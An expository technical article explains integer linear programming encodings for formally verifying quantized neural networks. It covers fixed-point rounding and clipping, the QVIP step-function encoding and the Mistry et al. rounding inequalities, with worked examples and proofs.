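# Integer linear programming encodings for verifying quantized neural networks

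## What a quantized layer computes and what it means to verify it

A quantized neural network computes with small integers. Its weights, inputs and layer outputs are integers of a few bits, often eight, and each integer stands for a scaled real number. Training usually produces a network of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Engineers quantize it because integer arithmetic takes less memory and energy and runs on cheap processors without floating-point hardware. Quantization is common. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tesla's self-driving chip, which is mainly meant to run 8-bit networks, and TensorFlow Lite, a toolkit that makes 8-bit quantization accessible to ordinary programmers.

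Verifying a network means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it fails. Testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. One way to get a proof is integer linear programming, which expresses the network's arithmetic as linear equations and inequalities over integers and passes them to a general-purpose optimization solver. This approach suits quantized networks because each layer just multiplies by constants, adds, rescales, rounds and clips. Only rounding and clipping are nonlinear, and they take most of the work to encode.

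### Fixed-point numbers

A fixed-point number is an integer that one reads as a real number after dividing it by a fixed power of two. Zhang and colleagues describe a format by its total number of bits Q, the number F of those bits that hold the fractional part, and whether it allows negative values. The integer û that represents a real number u is

û = clip(round(2^F · u), lowest, highest)

Clipping, also called saturation or clamping, replaces a value outside the representable range with the nearest end of that range. An unsigned Q-bit format ranges from 0 to 2^Q − 1, and a signed one ranges from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1.

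In a signed format with Q = 4 and F = 2, the integers run from −8 to 7 and stand for the real numbers from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. To convert 1.2345, we multiply by 4 to get 4.938 and round to 5, which stands for 1.25. Converting 3 would require the integer 12, which is out of range, so it is clipped to 7, which stands for 1.75. Rounding changes a number by at most half a step, but clipping can change it by any amount, so Zhang and colleagues assume formats wide enough that converting weights, biases and inputs never causes clipping. Mainstream frameworks use a more general map, with an arbitrary scale instead of a power of two and an integer offset called the zero point.

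### One layer, step by step

A layer is a row of neurons, each of which computes one integer from the outputs of the previous layer. The neuron multiplies each incoming integer by an integer weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The sum needs many more bits than the factors. With 784 inputs (the pixels of a small image) and unsigned 8-bit factors, it can reach 784 × 255 × 255, about 51 million. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) hold it in a 32-bit register in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, whose scheme TensorFlow Lite adopted. Formal models normally treat the sum as exact, which assumes that this register never overflows.

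Then comes rescaling. If the inputs count sixteenths and the weights count sixteenths, their products count 256ths, and division by 16 brings the sum back to sixteenths. The result usually has a fractional part, so the neuron rounds it and clips the rounded value to the range of the output format. In one line:

output = clip(round(2^e · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + 2^(F_out − F_b) · b), lb, ub)

The exponent e is F_out − F_in − F_w in the first hidden layer and −F_w in every later layer, where F_out, F_in, F_w and F_b are the numbers of fractional bits in the outputs, inputs, weights and biases. Multiplying and rounding the wide sum to bring it back to the output's bit width is usually called requantization.

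Ordinary networks apply an activation function to the sum, most often ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The formula above contains no ReLU. When the lower limit lb is 0, clipping has the same effect: a sum that rounds to −7 becomes 0, and a sum that rounds to 7 stays 7. Zhang and colleagues set lb to 0 in every hidden layer. In the output layer they use the lowest value of the output format, so that a signed format can carry negative scores. Jacob and colleagues found that their trained networks tended to use the whole range from 0 to 255, so a separate activation step no longer changed the result. Without a separate ReLU, an encoding needs one nonlinear function per neuron instead of two.

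Formal models use different rounding rules, and a proof holds only for the rule it encodes. The encoding of Zhang and colleagues rounds values to the nearest integer and rounds halves up. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) restates essentially the same layer but rounds halves to the nearest even integer, and it neither rounds nor clips the last layer. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) always rounds down. A scaled sum of 9.875 in a hidden layer therefore becomes 10 under the first two encodings and 9 under the third.

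### A network small enough to check by hand

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its inputs and layer outputs are unsigned 6-bit integers, from 0 to 63, in units of 1/16. The hidden neurons have weights (9, −20) and (24, 17), the output neurons have weights (−12, 10) and (13, 7), and all biases are zero. Every neuron divides its weighted sum by 16, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range from 0 to 63.

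On the input (10, 2), the first hidden neuron computes (9·10 − 20·2)/16 = 50/16 = 3.125, which rounds to 3. The second computes (24·10 + 17·2)/16 = 274/16 = 17.125, which rounds to 17. From the hidden values (3, 17), the first output neuron computes (−12·3 + 10·17)/16 = 134/16 = 8.375 and the second computes (13·3 + 7·17)/16 = 158/16 = 9.875. Rounding these values gives the output (8, 10).

The network classifies an input by the position of the largest output, choosing the lower position in a tie. Here the outputs are 8 and 10, so it predicts class 2. The input (10, 2) represents the real point (0.616, 0.114), for which the original floating-point network outputs about (0.499, 0.640). The quantized outputs represent 0.5 and 0.625, so quantization has changed little at this point.

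### Robustness, and the search for a counterexample

Verification papers study local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at an input if every integer input within a perturbation radius r gets the same class as the original. The radius is the largest change allowed to any single input value, counted in integer steps. Distance can also be measured in other ways, such as by the number of values changed. Some authors compare with the image's true label instead of the network's own answer. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the original correctly, and Zhang and colleagues run their robustness tests only on such images.

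At radius 1 around (10, 2) there are nine inputs, few enough to compute them all:

| Input | Hidden values | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (4, 15) | (6, 10) | 2 |
| (9, 2) | (3, 16) | (8, 9) | 2 |
| (9, 3) | (1, 17) | (10, 8) | 1 |
| (10, 1) | (4, 16) | (7, 10) | 2 |
| (10, 2) | (3, 17) | (8, 10) | 2 |
| (10, 3) | (2, 18) | (10, 10) | 1 |
| (11, 1) | (5, 18) | (8, 12) | 2 |
| (11, 2) | (4, 19) | (9, 12) | 2 |
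| (11, 3) | (2, 20) | (11, 10) | 1 |

The network is not robust at (10, 2), even to a change of one step. Raising the second input to 3 is enough to change the result, which at (10, 3) depends only on the tie rule. The maximum robustness radius at (10, 2), the largest radius at which the network is still robust, is therefore 0.

Enumeration stops working almost at once. A 784-pixel image has about 10^374 neighbours at radius 1, if no pixel sits at the end of its range. A solver has to reason about all of them together, and for that one turns the question round. Robustness is a statement about all inputs: whenever x lies in the region, the network's output on x has the property. Solvers of the kind discussed here look for a single assignment of values that satisfies a list of constraints. So one negates the statement and asks for an x such that

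- x lies in the region,
- y is the network's output on x, and
- y violates the property.

If the solver finds such an x, then x is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the property holds for every input in the region. This reversal also works for properties other than robustness. Mistry and colleagues use it for aircraft collision avoidance rules, and Zhang and colleagues note that it works for any property expressible in integer linear constraints.

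### Why the real-valued network will not do

Good verifiers for real-valued networks existed before any for quantized networks, but a property proved for the original network can fail for its quantized copy. Mistry and colleagues give a small example. Their network has two inputs, the first between 2.09375 and 3 and the second between 0.5 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output y is at least 2.09375. The property holds in real arithmetic, but when they convert the network to 8-bit fixed-point numbers with four fractional bits, the smallest output becomes 2.0625, which violates the property.

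The loss comes from rounding the lower limit 2.09375, which is 33.5 sixteenths, down to 33 sixteenths, or 2.0625. The output falls short by the same half step. The property in this example was set exactly at the edge, and a small safety margin would have absorbed the error. Classification has no such margin built in, so a fraction of a step can swap the order of two close scores.

In the running example, rounding changes the answer at (11, 3). With the integer weights but no rounding, the hidden values are 2.4375 and 19.6875 and the outputs are about 10.48 and 10.59, so the answer is class 2. With rounding, the hidden values are 2 and 20 and the outputs are 11 and 10, so the answer is class 1. A verifier that ignored rounding would pass this input, which the real device misclassifies.

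Adding bits can make a quantized network more or less robust, so a proof about one precision does not carry over to another. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) built a seven-neuron network and evaluated it with one, two and three fractional bits. Within a distance of 1 around the input 3/2, only the two-bit version admits an attack. Within a distance of 2 around 9/2, only the two-bit version is robust. This happens because a rounded value can move up or down as bits are added. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. On a digit classifier with 890 neurons, Giacobbe and colleagues found that Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks, gave wrong results for the quantized versions, and did so more often with fewer bits.

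### What the solver does

A linear program is a list of linear constraints, such as 3x − 2y ≤ 7, on real-valued variables, often with a linear quantity to maximize. For verification, it is mostly enough to check feasibility, that is, whether any assignment satisfies all the constraints. In an integer linear program (ILP), all variables must be integers, and in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), only some of them must be.

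An encoding needs integer variables because linear constraints alone cannot describe a network. If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does their midpoint, but clipping breaks this property. In the running example, a sum of −16 gives 0 and a sum of 16 gives 1, but the neuron cannot produce the midpoint, an output of 0.5 for a sum of 0. Mistry and colleagues point out that solvers also have no built-in operation for shifting or rounding, so an encoding must build both from inequalities.

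The standard device for expressing a choice is a binary variable, an integer variable restricted to 0 or 1, together with a large constant M. Suppose x lies between 0 and 63 and must satisfy "x ≤ 5 or x ≥ 10". Introduce a binary variable b and write

x ≤ 5 + 58·(1 − b)
x ≥ 10 − 10·b

When b = 1, the first line becomes x ≤ 5, and the second becomes x ≥ 0, which adds no new restriction. When b = 0, the second line becomes x ≥ 10, and the first becomes x ≤ 63, which adds no new restriction. Inequalities that a binary variable can switch off like this are called big-M constraints. Here M is 58 in the first line and 10 in the second. Some solvers, such as Gurobi and CPLEX, also accept indicator constraints, which state directly that a constraint applies only when b has a given value.

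An ILP solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying all combinations. It first drops the integrality requirement and solves the resulting linear relaxation, an ordinary linear program that is comparatively quick to solve. Every integer solution also solves the relaxation, so if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. If the relaxation has a solution with fractional values, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, splits the problem in two on that variable, and repeats the procedure on each part.

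For example, let a and b be binary variables with 2a − 2b = 1. No integers satisfy this equation, since the left side is even, but the relaxation allows a = 0.5 and b = 0. The solver splits on a. If a = 0, then b = −0.5, which is out of range, so the solver rules out this branch without trying b = 0 and b = 1 separately. If a = 1, then b = 0.5, so the solver splits on b and gets the false equations 2 = 1 and 0 = 1. The solver has now ruled out every branch and reports that no solution exists, which in a verification task proves the property being checked.

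The solver can discard branches earlier when the relaxation is closer to the integer problem. In the "x ≤ 5 or x ≥ 10" example, b = 0.5 lets x take the forbidden value 7. An unnecessarily large M loosens the relaxation further. If M is 58,000 instead of 58, even b = 0.999 permits x = 63, and the relaxation rules out almost nothing.

### Sound, complete and expensive

A verifier is sound if its verdict "safe" is always right, and complete if it eventually reports every safe case as safe. In the running example, a program that tried only the six inputs in the table whose second value is 1 or 2 would be unsound, because it would find no misclassification and wrongly declare the network robust at radius 1.

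If the region consists of those same six inputs, the network is safe, since all six get class 2. An incomplete method might track only the range of each neuron. The hidden values lie between 3 and 5 and between 15 and 19. If the method treats these ranges as independent, it finds that the first output lies between 6 and 10 and the second between 9 and 12. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out a tie or a larger first output, although neither occurs. It therefore fails to prove that the network is safe, though it would never call an unsafe network safe.

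The integer solutions of an exact encoding are precisely the input-output pairs of the network. An encoding that omits a real pair may miss a counterexample, and one that includes a false pair may produce a counterexample that the network does not reproduce. Verification with an exact encoding is sound and complete if the solver answers correctly and has unlimited time.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking a quantized network against linear constraints is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time in every case. Lower precision does not remove this worst-case difficulty, because the proof encodes logic problems as networks whose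 only parameters are 0, 1/2 and 1, which even very crude formats represent exactly. Debbas and colleagues accordingly describe the exact methods as sound and complete but computationally demanding and hard to scale. The theorem covers only the worst case, so encodings may still differ greatly in speed on the networks people use.

### Who came first

The idea began with binarized neural networks, whose weights and layer outputs are −1 or 1. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, rescales it with real-valued constants and outputs the sign of the result. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2018) first encodes this as an MILP, with big-M constraints for the sign, and then removes the real-valued variables to get a pure ILP. This works because the weighted sum is an integer, so comparing it with a real threshold is the same as comparing it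 with that threshold rounded up. In the paper's small example, a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ and five real-valued parameters reduces to one that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1 and −1 otherwise.

In that work, the ILP encoding was an intermediate step toward a Boolean formula, which performed better. At perturbation radius 1, the Boolean solver settled 180 of 200 cases on images of handwritten digits, and the ILP solver settled 130. This is weak evidence about wider integers. When every weight is −1 or 1, a neuron counts how many inputs agree with its weights, which Boolean logic can express compactly. That shortcut isn't available when weights have several bits.

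Giacobbe and colleagues presented the first complete method for multi-bit networks in 2019, using bit-vector SMT, which reasons about machine integers bit by bit. Two integer linear encodings followed in 2022, about two months apart. The paper by Mistry and colleagues appeared online on 9 August, and Zhang and colleagues presented theirs, with a tool named QVIP, at a conference in October. Each team described its work as the first of its kind. The dates are too close to show who had the idea first, and the encodings differ enough that the work looks independent. Both claims also hold only if single-bit networks are excluded. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their encoding a non-trivial generalization of the single-bit encoding by Narodytska and colleagues.

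Both 2022 encodings assume plain fixed-point numbers. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the tool EQV, instead encodes the arithmetic that PyTorch and TensorFlow use.

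## One binary variable for each possible output value: the QVIP encoding

QVIP handles rounding and clipping together. Zhang and colleagues give each possible output value of a neuron its own binary variable and constrain exactly one of these variables to equal 1. Two inequalities relate the selected value to the neuron's weighted sum.

### Rounding and clipping form a staircase

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum after rescaling and before rounding. In the example network, where outputs run from 0 to 63, the neuron's output is

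- 0 if z < 0.5,
- 1 if 0.5 ≤ z < 1.5,
- 2 if 1.5 ≤ z < 2.5, and so on, up to
- 62 if 61.5 ≤ z < 62.5,
- 63 if z ≥ 62.5.

This is a step function. The middle steps have width 1 and perform the rounding. The first and last steps extend indefinitely outward and perform the clipping. Because the lowest step has the value 0, the function also applies ReLU.

A neuron with outputs from lb to ub has k = ub − lb + 1 steps, and step i has the value lb + i − 1.

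### The four constraints

The encoding works for any step function. Suppose f has the value t₁ for a₀ ≤ x < a₁, the value t₂ for a₁ ≤ x < a₂, and so on up to t_k for a_(k−1) ≤ x < a_k. Zhang and colleagues introduce binary variables v₁, …, v_k, one for each step, and describe y = f(x) by

(1) v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k = 1

(2) y = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + t_k·v_k

(3) x < a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k·v_k

(4) x ≥ a₀v₁ + a₁v₂ + … + a_(k−1)·v_k

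Constraint (1) requires exactly one binary variable to be 1, so each sum on the right of the other constraints reduces to a single term. For example, if v₄ = 1, the constraints become y = t₄, x < a₄ and x ≥ a₃.

For a neuron, a₀ is −∞ and a_k is +∞, but a solver cannot take infinity as a coefficient, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with −M and M, where M is an extremely large integer. M occurs only twice, next to v_k in (3) and next to v₁ in (4). When v_k = 1, constraint (3) becomes x < M, which holds for every sum the neuron can produce, so the last step has no effective upper end. Similarly, the first step has no effective lower end.

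The weights determine how large M must be. In the example network, every input and hidden value lies between 0 and 63, so the first hidden neuron's sum lies between −20·63/16 = −78.75 and 9·63/16 = 35.4375. The second hidden neuron has the largest sum of all four neurons, (24 + 17)·63/16 = 161.4375, so M = 162 is enough for the whole network. If M is too small, the encoding can exclude valid inputs. For example, the input (0, 50) gives the first hidden neuron a sum of −62.5. With M = 50, this sum lies below even the first step, so no choice of binaries satisfies the constraints and the solver would miss a counterexample at this input. An M larger than necessary is safe but loosens the linear relaxation.

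### Proof that the constraints are exact

The claim is that, for given x and y, some choice of binaries satisfies (1) to (4) if and only if y = f(x), provided that M exceeds the absolute value of every possible x.

Suppose first that some choice of binaries satisfies the constraints. By (1), exactly one of them, say v_i, is 1. Then (2) gives y = t_i, while (3) and (4) give a_(i−1) ≤ x < a_i. So x lies on step i, where f equals t_i, and therefore y = f(x).

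Now suppose that y = f(x). The steps cover all possible values of x without overlapping, so x lies on exactly one of them, say step i. Set v_i to 1 and all other binaries to 0. Then (1) holds, (2) holds because y = t_i, and (3) and (4) hold because x lies between the ends of step i.

The second half also shows that x determines all the binary variables, so each input has exactly one solution, which gives each neuron's step.

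Zhang and colleagues extend the encoding from one neuron to a network by replacing x with the neuron's weighted sum, a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs. This removes the real-valued variable x and leaves only integer and binary variables, so the result is a pure ILP. The encoding remains exact because, once the input is fixed, the constraints allow each neuron in the first hidden layer only one possible output, these outputs determine those of the next layer, and so on to the last.

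The proof does not require steps of equal width or values that rise by 1. The same four constraints also cover a neuron that always rounds down, whose steps are t ≤ x < t + 1, and a quantized sigmoid (an S-shaped activation function), whose steps have unequal widths, but Zhang and colleagues tested only ReLU networks.

The single-bit networks of Narodytska and colleagues are the special case with two steps, which have values −1 and 1 and meet at x = 0. Constraints (3) and (4) then reduce to x < M·v₂ and x ≥ −M·v₁, a standard big-M encoding of the sign of x.

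### The first hidden neuron written out

With x₁ and x₂ for the two inputs of the example network and y for the first hidden neuron's output, the neuron's four constraints are

v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆₄ = 1

y = 0·v₁ + 1·v₂ + 2·v₃ + … + 63·v₆₄

(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 < 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃ + M·v₆₄

(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 ≥ −M·v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 1.5v₃ + … + 62.5v₆₄

The numbering is off by one from the outputs, since v₁ belongs to the output 0. On the input (10, 2) the left side of both inequalities is 50/16 = 3.125. The table shows what happens for a few choices of the binary that equals 1:

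| Binary equal to 1 | Output y | Upper end | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 3.125 < 0.5: false | 3.125 ≥ −M: true |
| v₃ | 2 | 3.125 < 2.5: false | 3.125 ≥ 1.5: true |
| v₄ | 3 | 3.125 < 3.5: true | 3.125 ≥ 2.5: true |
| v₅ | 4 | 3.125 < 4.5: true | 3.125 ≥ 3.5: false |
| v₆₄ | 63 | 3.125 < M: true | 3.125 ≥ 62.5: false |

Setting any binary before v₄ to 1 violates the upper bound, and setting any binary after v₄ to 1 violates the lower bound. So v₄ must be 1, and the output is 3.

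For the input (2, 4), the sum is (18 − 80)/16 = −3.875. Every step from the second onward has a lower end of at least 0.5, so only v₁ can be 1, and the output is clipped to 0.

The other three neurons have constraints of the same form with their own weights. The complete encoding of the example network has 16 constraints, 256 binaries, four neuron outputs and two inputs. On the input (10, 2), the solution sets exactly one binary per neuron to 1, corresponding to the outputs 3 and 17 in the hidden layer and 8 and 10 in the output layer.

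### Strict inequalities and ties

Constraint (3) is a strict inequality, but QVIP uses the solver Gurobi, which accepts only ≤, ≥ and =. Gurobi's support article gives two reasons. First, a problem with strict inequalities may have no optimal solution, because solutions can get ever closer to the excluded boundary without reaching it. Second, a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic and tolerances cannot in practice distinguish x < a from x ≤ a. Users who need x < a must choose a margin themselves and write, for example, x ≤ a − 0.001.

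The arithmetic of a quantized network determines which margins are safe, whereas in many applications the margin is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues write the strict constraint as g < 0, where g is the left side minus the right side, and replace it with g + ε ≤ 0 for a small positive constant ε. In the example, 9x₁ − 20x₂ is an integer, so the scaled sum is a multiple of 1/16. The step ends (0.5, 1.5 and so on) and the integer M are also multiples of 1/16. So g is a multiple of 1/16, and if it is negative, it is at most −1/16. Any ε between 0 and 1/16 therefore gives exactly the same integer solutions as the strict inequality. In exact arithmetic ε = 1/16 also works, and after multiplication by 16 it amounts to replacing a < b, for integers a and b, with a ≤ b − 1.

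Errors in ε have different consequences depending on their direction:

- With ε = 0, neighbouring steps share an end. The input (24, 8) has a sum of exactly 56/16 = 3.5, so the solver may choose the output 3 or the output 4. The network itself outputs 4. This false pair can lead to a false counterexample, but a proof of safety remains valid.
- With ε = 0.1, there are gaps between the steps. The input (15, 4) has a sum of 55/16 = 3.4375, which is too large for the step of 3, now ending at 3.4, and too small for the step of 4, which begins at 3.5. The input drops out of the encoding, and the solver may declare an unsafe network safe.

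The second error is the dangerous one, and larger networks leave a narrower range of suitable values for ε. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested have 8 fractional bits in their inputs, Q − 1 in their weights and Q − 2 in their layer outputs, where Q is 4, 6, 8 or 10. In the first hidden layer, the scaling exponent is (Q − 2) − 8 − (Q − 1) = −9, so the sums are multiples of 1/512, or about 0.002, at every precision. The biases have as many fractional bits as the outputs, so they add only integers. In later layers, the sums are multiples of 1/2^(Q−1), which is 1/8 for 4 bits and 1/512 for 10 bits. An ε of 0.001 is small enough for all of these networks, but 0.01 would drop inputs in the first hidden layer. ε can't be arbitrarily small either, because solutions satisfy constraints only to within a tolerance, according to the *Constraints* page of Gurobi's manual.

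The strict inequality also makes the encoding round halves up. Each step includes its lower end and excludes its upper end, so 2.5 becomes 3 and, in an output layer with a signed format, −3.5 becomes −3. Some hardware rounds halves away from zero, which turns −3.5 into −4, or to the nearest even integer, which turns 2.5 into 2. Ties are not rare in small networks. Of the 4,096 possible inputs, 256 put the first hidden neuron's sum on a tie, although clipping gives the same result under every rounding rule when the sum is negative.

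The rounding rule is easy to change in this encoding because the ends of the steps are coefficients. When ties round to the even integer, the steps of even outputs include both ends and the steps of odd outputs include neither. To encode this using only ≤ and ≥, one moves both ends of every odd step inward by ε and leaves the even steps unchanged. The encoding still needs four constraints.

### How large the encoding gets

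The number of constraints is at most four times the number of neurons, whatever the precision. But a neuron that uses the whole range of its Q-bit output needs 2^Q binaries, one for each step, so each additional output bit doubles the number of binaries. The precision of the weights doesn't affect this count because weights appear only as coefficients.

The table gives the numbers for two of the architectures that Zhang and colleagues tested on images of handwritten digits. The first has 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and the second has an extra hidden layer of 32 neurons. The input layer needs no binary variables, so only the other 74 neurons in the first network and 106 in the second count.

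| Output bits | Binaries per neuron | Binaries, 74 neurons | Binaries, 106 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,184 | 1,696 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,736 | 6,784 |
| 8 | 256 | 18,944 | 27,136 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 75,776 | 108,544 |

In every row, the first network has 296 constraints and the second has 424. These small numbers are a little misleading because the constraints are long. At 8 bits, the two inequalities for a neuron in the first hidden layer each contain 784 inputs and 256 binary variables. The neuron's four constraints have 2,592 terms in total if none of its weights is zero.

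Branching on these binaries also splits the possible outputs unevenly. Setting v₄ to 1 fixes the neuron's output at 3, while setting it to 0 leaves the other 63 values open.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* criticizes the encoding for introducing many redundant variables, and the example network has many. The first hidden neuron's sum never exceeds 35.4375, so its output never exceeds 35, and the 28 binaries for the outputs 36 to 63 are 0 for every possible input. Restricting the inputs to a small region rules out more outputs. Zhang and colleagues remove such binaries by computing a range for each neuron before they call the solver, so the table shows the worst case, and Gurobi usually receives fewer binaries.

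Q binary variables are enough to identify one of 2^Q steps, so an encoding doesn't need one binary variable per step. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for step functions in general, building on earlier work in integer programming. Each step gets a binary code and a continuous weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 1. For each code bit, two inequalities force a step's weight to 0 if its code differs from the chosen value of that bit. With four steps, for example, the codes could be 00, 01, 11 and 10. If both bits are 1, only the third step, with code 11, can have a positive weight, so its weight is 1.

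For an 8-bit neuron, this reduces the number of binary variables from 256 to 8. The 256 original variables remain but become continuous, and the code bits add 16 inequalities. Li and colleagues designed the method for Ising machines, special-purpose hardware on which every binary variable uses up a scarce physical unit. A conventional solver such as Gurobi has no such limit. Their inequalities include both ends of every step, so when a sum falls on a boundary, the output may take either neighbouring value. Exact rounding would need the same ε as in QVIP.

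## Two inequalities for rounding and big-M constraints for clipping

QVIP's step functions handle rounding and clipping together, but Mistry and colleagues encode them separately. They use one integer variable and two inequalities for rounding, and a few big-M or indicator constraints for clipping. This encoding stays the same size at any bit width, so the number of binary variables does not have to grow with the precision.

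### Rounding down

In their networks, every rescaling is a division by a power of two. A processor does this by shifting the integer to the right, which drops the lowest bits and so rounds the quotient down. An MILP solver can divide by a constant, but the encoding has to remove the fractional part.

Let η be the integer before the shift, F the number of places, and η′ = η/2^F the exact quotient. Mistry and colleagues introduce an integer variable ζ and require

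η′ − offset ≤ ζ ≤ η′

where offset is a constant with 1 − 2^−F ≤ offset < 1. Their theorem says that exactly one integer ζ satisfies both inequalities, namely η′ rounded down. The proof has two cases.

If η′ is an integer, then ζ = η′ satisfies both inequalities. Any larger integer violates the second. Any smaller integer is at most η′ − 1, which is less than η′ − offset because offset is less than 1, so it violates the first.

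If η′ is not an integer, write η′ = n + f, where n is an integer and f lies strictly between 0 and 1. The correct result is n. Since η′ is a multiple of 2^−F, so is f, and f is therefore at most 1 − 2^−F. Hence f ≤ offset, which gives η′ − offset ≤ n, so n satisfies both inequalities. The integer n + 1 fails because it exceeds η′, and n − 1 fails because η′ − offset > η′ − 1 = n − 1 + f > n − 1.

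The paper's example shifts 55 right by two bits. The quotient is 13.75, and the offset must be at least 0.75. With an offset of 0.75, the constraints become 13 ≤ ζ ≤ 13.75, so the integer ζ is 13. In binary, the shift drops the last two digits of 110111 and leaves 1101.

Negative numbers also round down, so shifting −5 right by two places gives −2, because −5/4 = −1.25. Software that divides with the C operator "/" gets −1 instead, because C rounds integer quotients toward zero. A proof made with these inequalities would not apply to such software.

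The offset is in effect equivalent to QVIP's ε, with offset = 1 − ε, and a bad choice has the same consequences. With offset = 0.5, the shift of 55 gives 13.25 ≤ ζ ≤ 13.75, which no integer satisfies. With offset = 1, ζ can be either 12 or 13 when the quotient is exactly 13.

### Rounding to the nearest integer, without ε

Rounding to the nearest integer with halves rounded up is the same as adding 1/2 and then rounding down. The inequalities become

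η′ + 0.5 − offset ≤ ζ ≤ η′ + 0.5

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* uses the same pair, written as ζ − η′ ≤ 0.5 and η′ − ζ ≤ 0.5 − ε.

When the scale is a power of two, neither ε nor the offset is necessary. They are there only because the quotient is a fraction, and multiplying through by 2^F removes the fraction. Take the first hidden neuron of the example network, with the integer sum s = 9x₁ − 20x₂, and let r be its rounded value before clipping. Rounding to the nearest integer means r − 0.5 ≤ s/16 < r + 0.5. Multiplying by 16 and subtracting 16r gives −8 ≤ s − 16r < 8. The middle term is an integer, so "less than 8" means "at most 7":

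−8 ≤ 9x₁ − 20x₂ − 16r ≤ 7

The 16 integers from −8 to 7 are the possible remainders on division by 16, and every s has exactly one r that puts the remainder in this range. Four inputs from the earlier sections show how it works:

| Input | Sum s | Rounded value r | s − 16r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| (15, 4) | 55 | 3 | 7 |
| (24, 8) | 56 | 4 | −8 |
| (2, 4) | −62 | −4 | 2 |

QVIP's encoding excludes the input (15, 4) when ε is too large and leaves the tie at (24, 8) ambiguous when ε is 0. In the encoding here, both inputs have a single solution, and there is no constant to tune.

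For a shift by F places, the general form is −2^(F−1) ≤ s − 2^F·r ≤ 2^(F−1) − 1 for rounding to the nearest integer and 0 ≤ s − 2^F·r ≤ 2^F − 1 for rounding down. Brinkmann and Drechsler used the rounding-down form for right shifts in hardware designs in *RTL-Datapath Verification using Integer Linear Programming*, two decades before the neural network encodings. Shifting 55 by two places gives 0 ≤ 55 − 4r ≤ 3, so r = 13, and the remainder, 3, is the value of the two dropped bits.

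Rounding ties to the nearest even integer, the rule in the model of Debbas and colleagues, takes a little more. Write r = 2h + p with h an integer and p a binary variable, so that p = 1 exactly when r is odd. Then

−8 + p ≤ s − 16r ≤ 8 − p

The value s = 8, a tie between 0 and 1, rounds to 0. Setting r = 0 gives a difference of 8, which p = 0 allows, while r = 1 gives −8, which is below the minimum of −7 for p = 1. Similarly, s = 24, a tie between 1 and 2, rounds to 2. This rule needs one more binary variable and one more integer variable than rounding halves up.

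This requires the scale to be a power of two, or at least a fraction with a manageable denominator. PyTorch and TensorFlow use arbitrary real numbers as scales, so encodings of their networks generally keep the ε.

### Inputs with different fixed-point types

Mistry and colleagues also allow each neuron its own fixed-point type. They write Q3.5 for a number with three integer bits, including the sign, and five fractional bits. A neuron cannot add integers that count 32nds to integers that count quarters, so it first shifts all its inputs to the smallest number of fractional bits among them. Their example has four inputs, of which the coarsest has two fractional bits:

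| Real value | Type | Stored integer | Shift | Aligned integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.473 | Q3.5 | 111 | 3 places | 13 |
| 6.675 | Q4.4 | 106 | 2 places | 26 |
| 11.81 | Q5.3 | 94 | 1 place | 47 |
| 24.71 | Q6.2 | 98 | none | 98 |

The weights 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25 are stored in quarters, as the integers 1, 1, −1 and 1. The products are in sixteenths, and their sum is 13 + 26 − 47 + 98 = 90. The bias of −1.36 is −21.76 sixteenths, which the paper stores as −21, although its own rule of rounding down gives −22. The total is therefore 69 instead of 68. The output type Q5.3 uses eighths, so the neuron shifts the total right by one more bit. Both 69 and 68 become 34, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the output here. The output 34 represents 4.25, while the real-valued neuron computes about 4.40.

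Alignment loses precision, since 3.473 has become 13 quarters, or 3.25. The deployed network loses the same precision when it performs these shifts, so the encoding must reproduce them. Mistry and colleagues divide each stored integer by its power of two, keep the result in a real-valued variable, multiply it by the new power of two and apply the two rounding inequalities. These real-valued variables are partly why their program is mixed-integer. The integer form doesn't need them. For the first input, 0 ≤ A − 8X ≤ 7 links the stored value A directly to the aligned value X. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* avoids real-valued variables because, in its authors' experience, solvers handle pure ILPs more easily than MILPs.

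When a network uses several types, shifts of different lengths need different offsets. Mistry and colleagues recommend using 1 − 2^(−2B) for all of them, where B is the total number of bits. An alignment shifts by at most B − 1 places and a rescaling by at most 2B − 2, so this value satisfies the theorem's condition for every shift in the network. For 8 bits it is about 0.999985.

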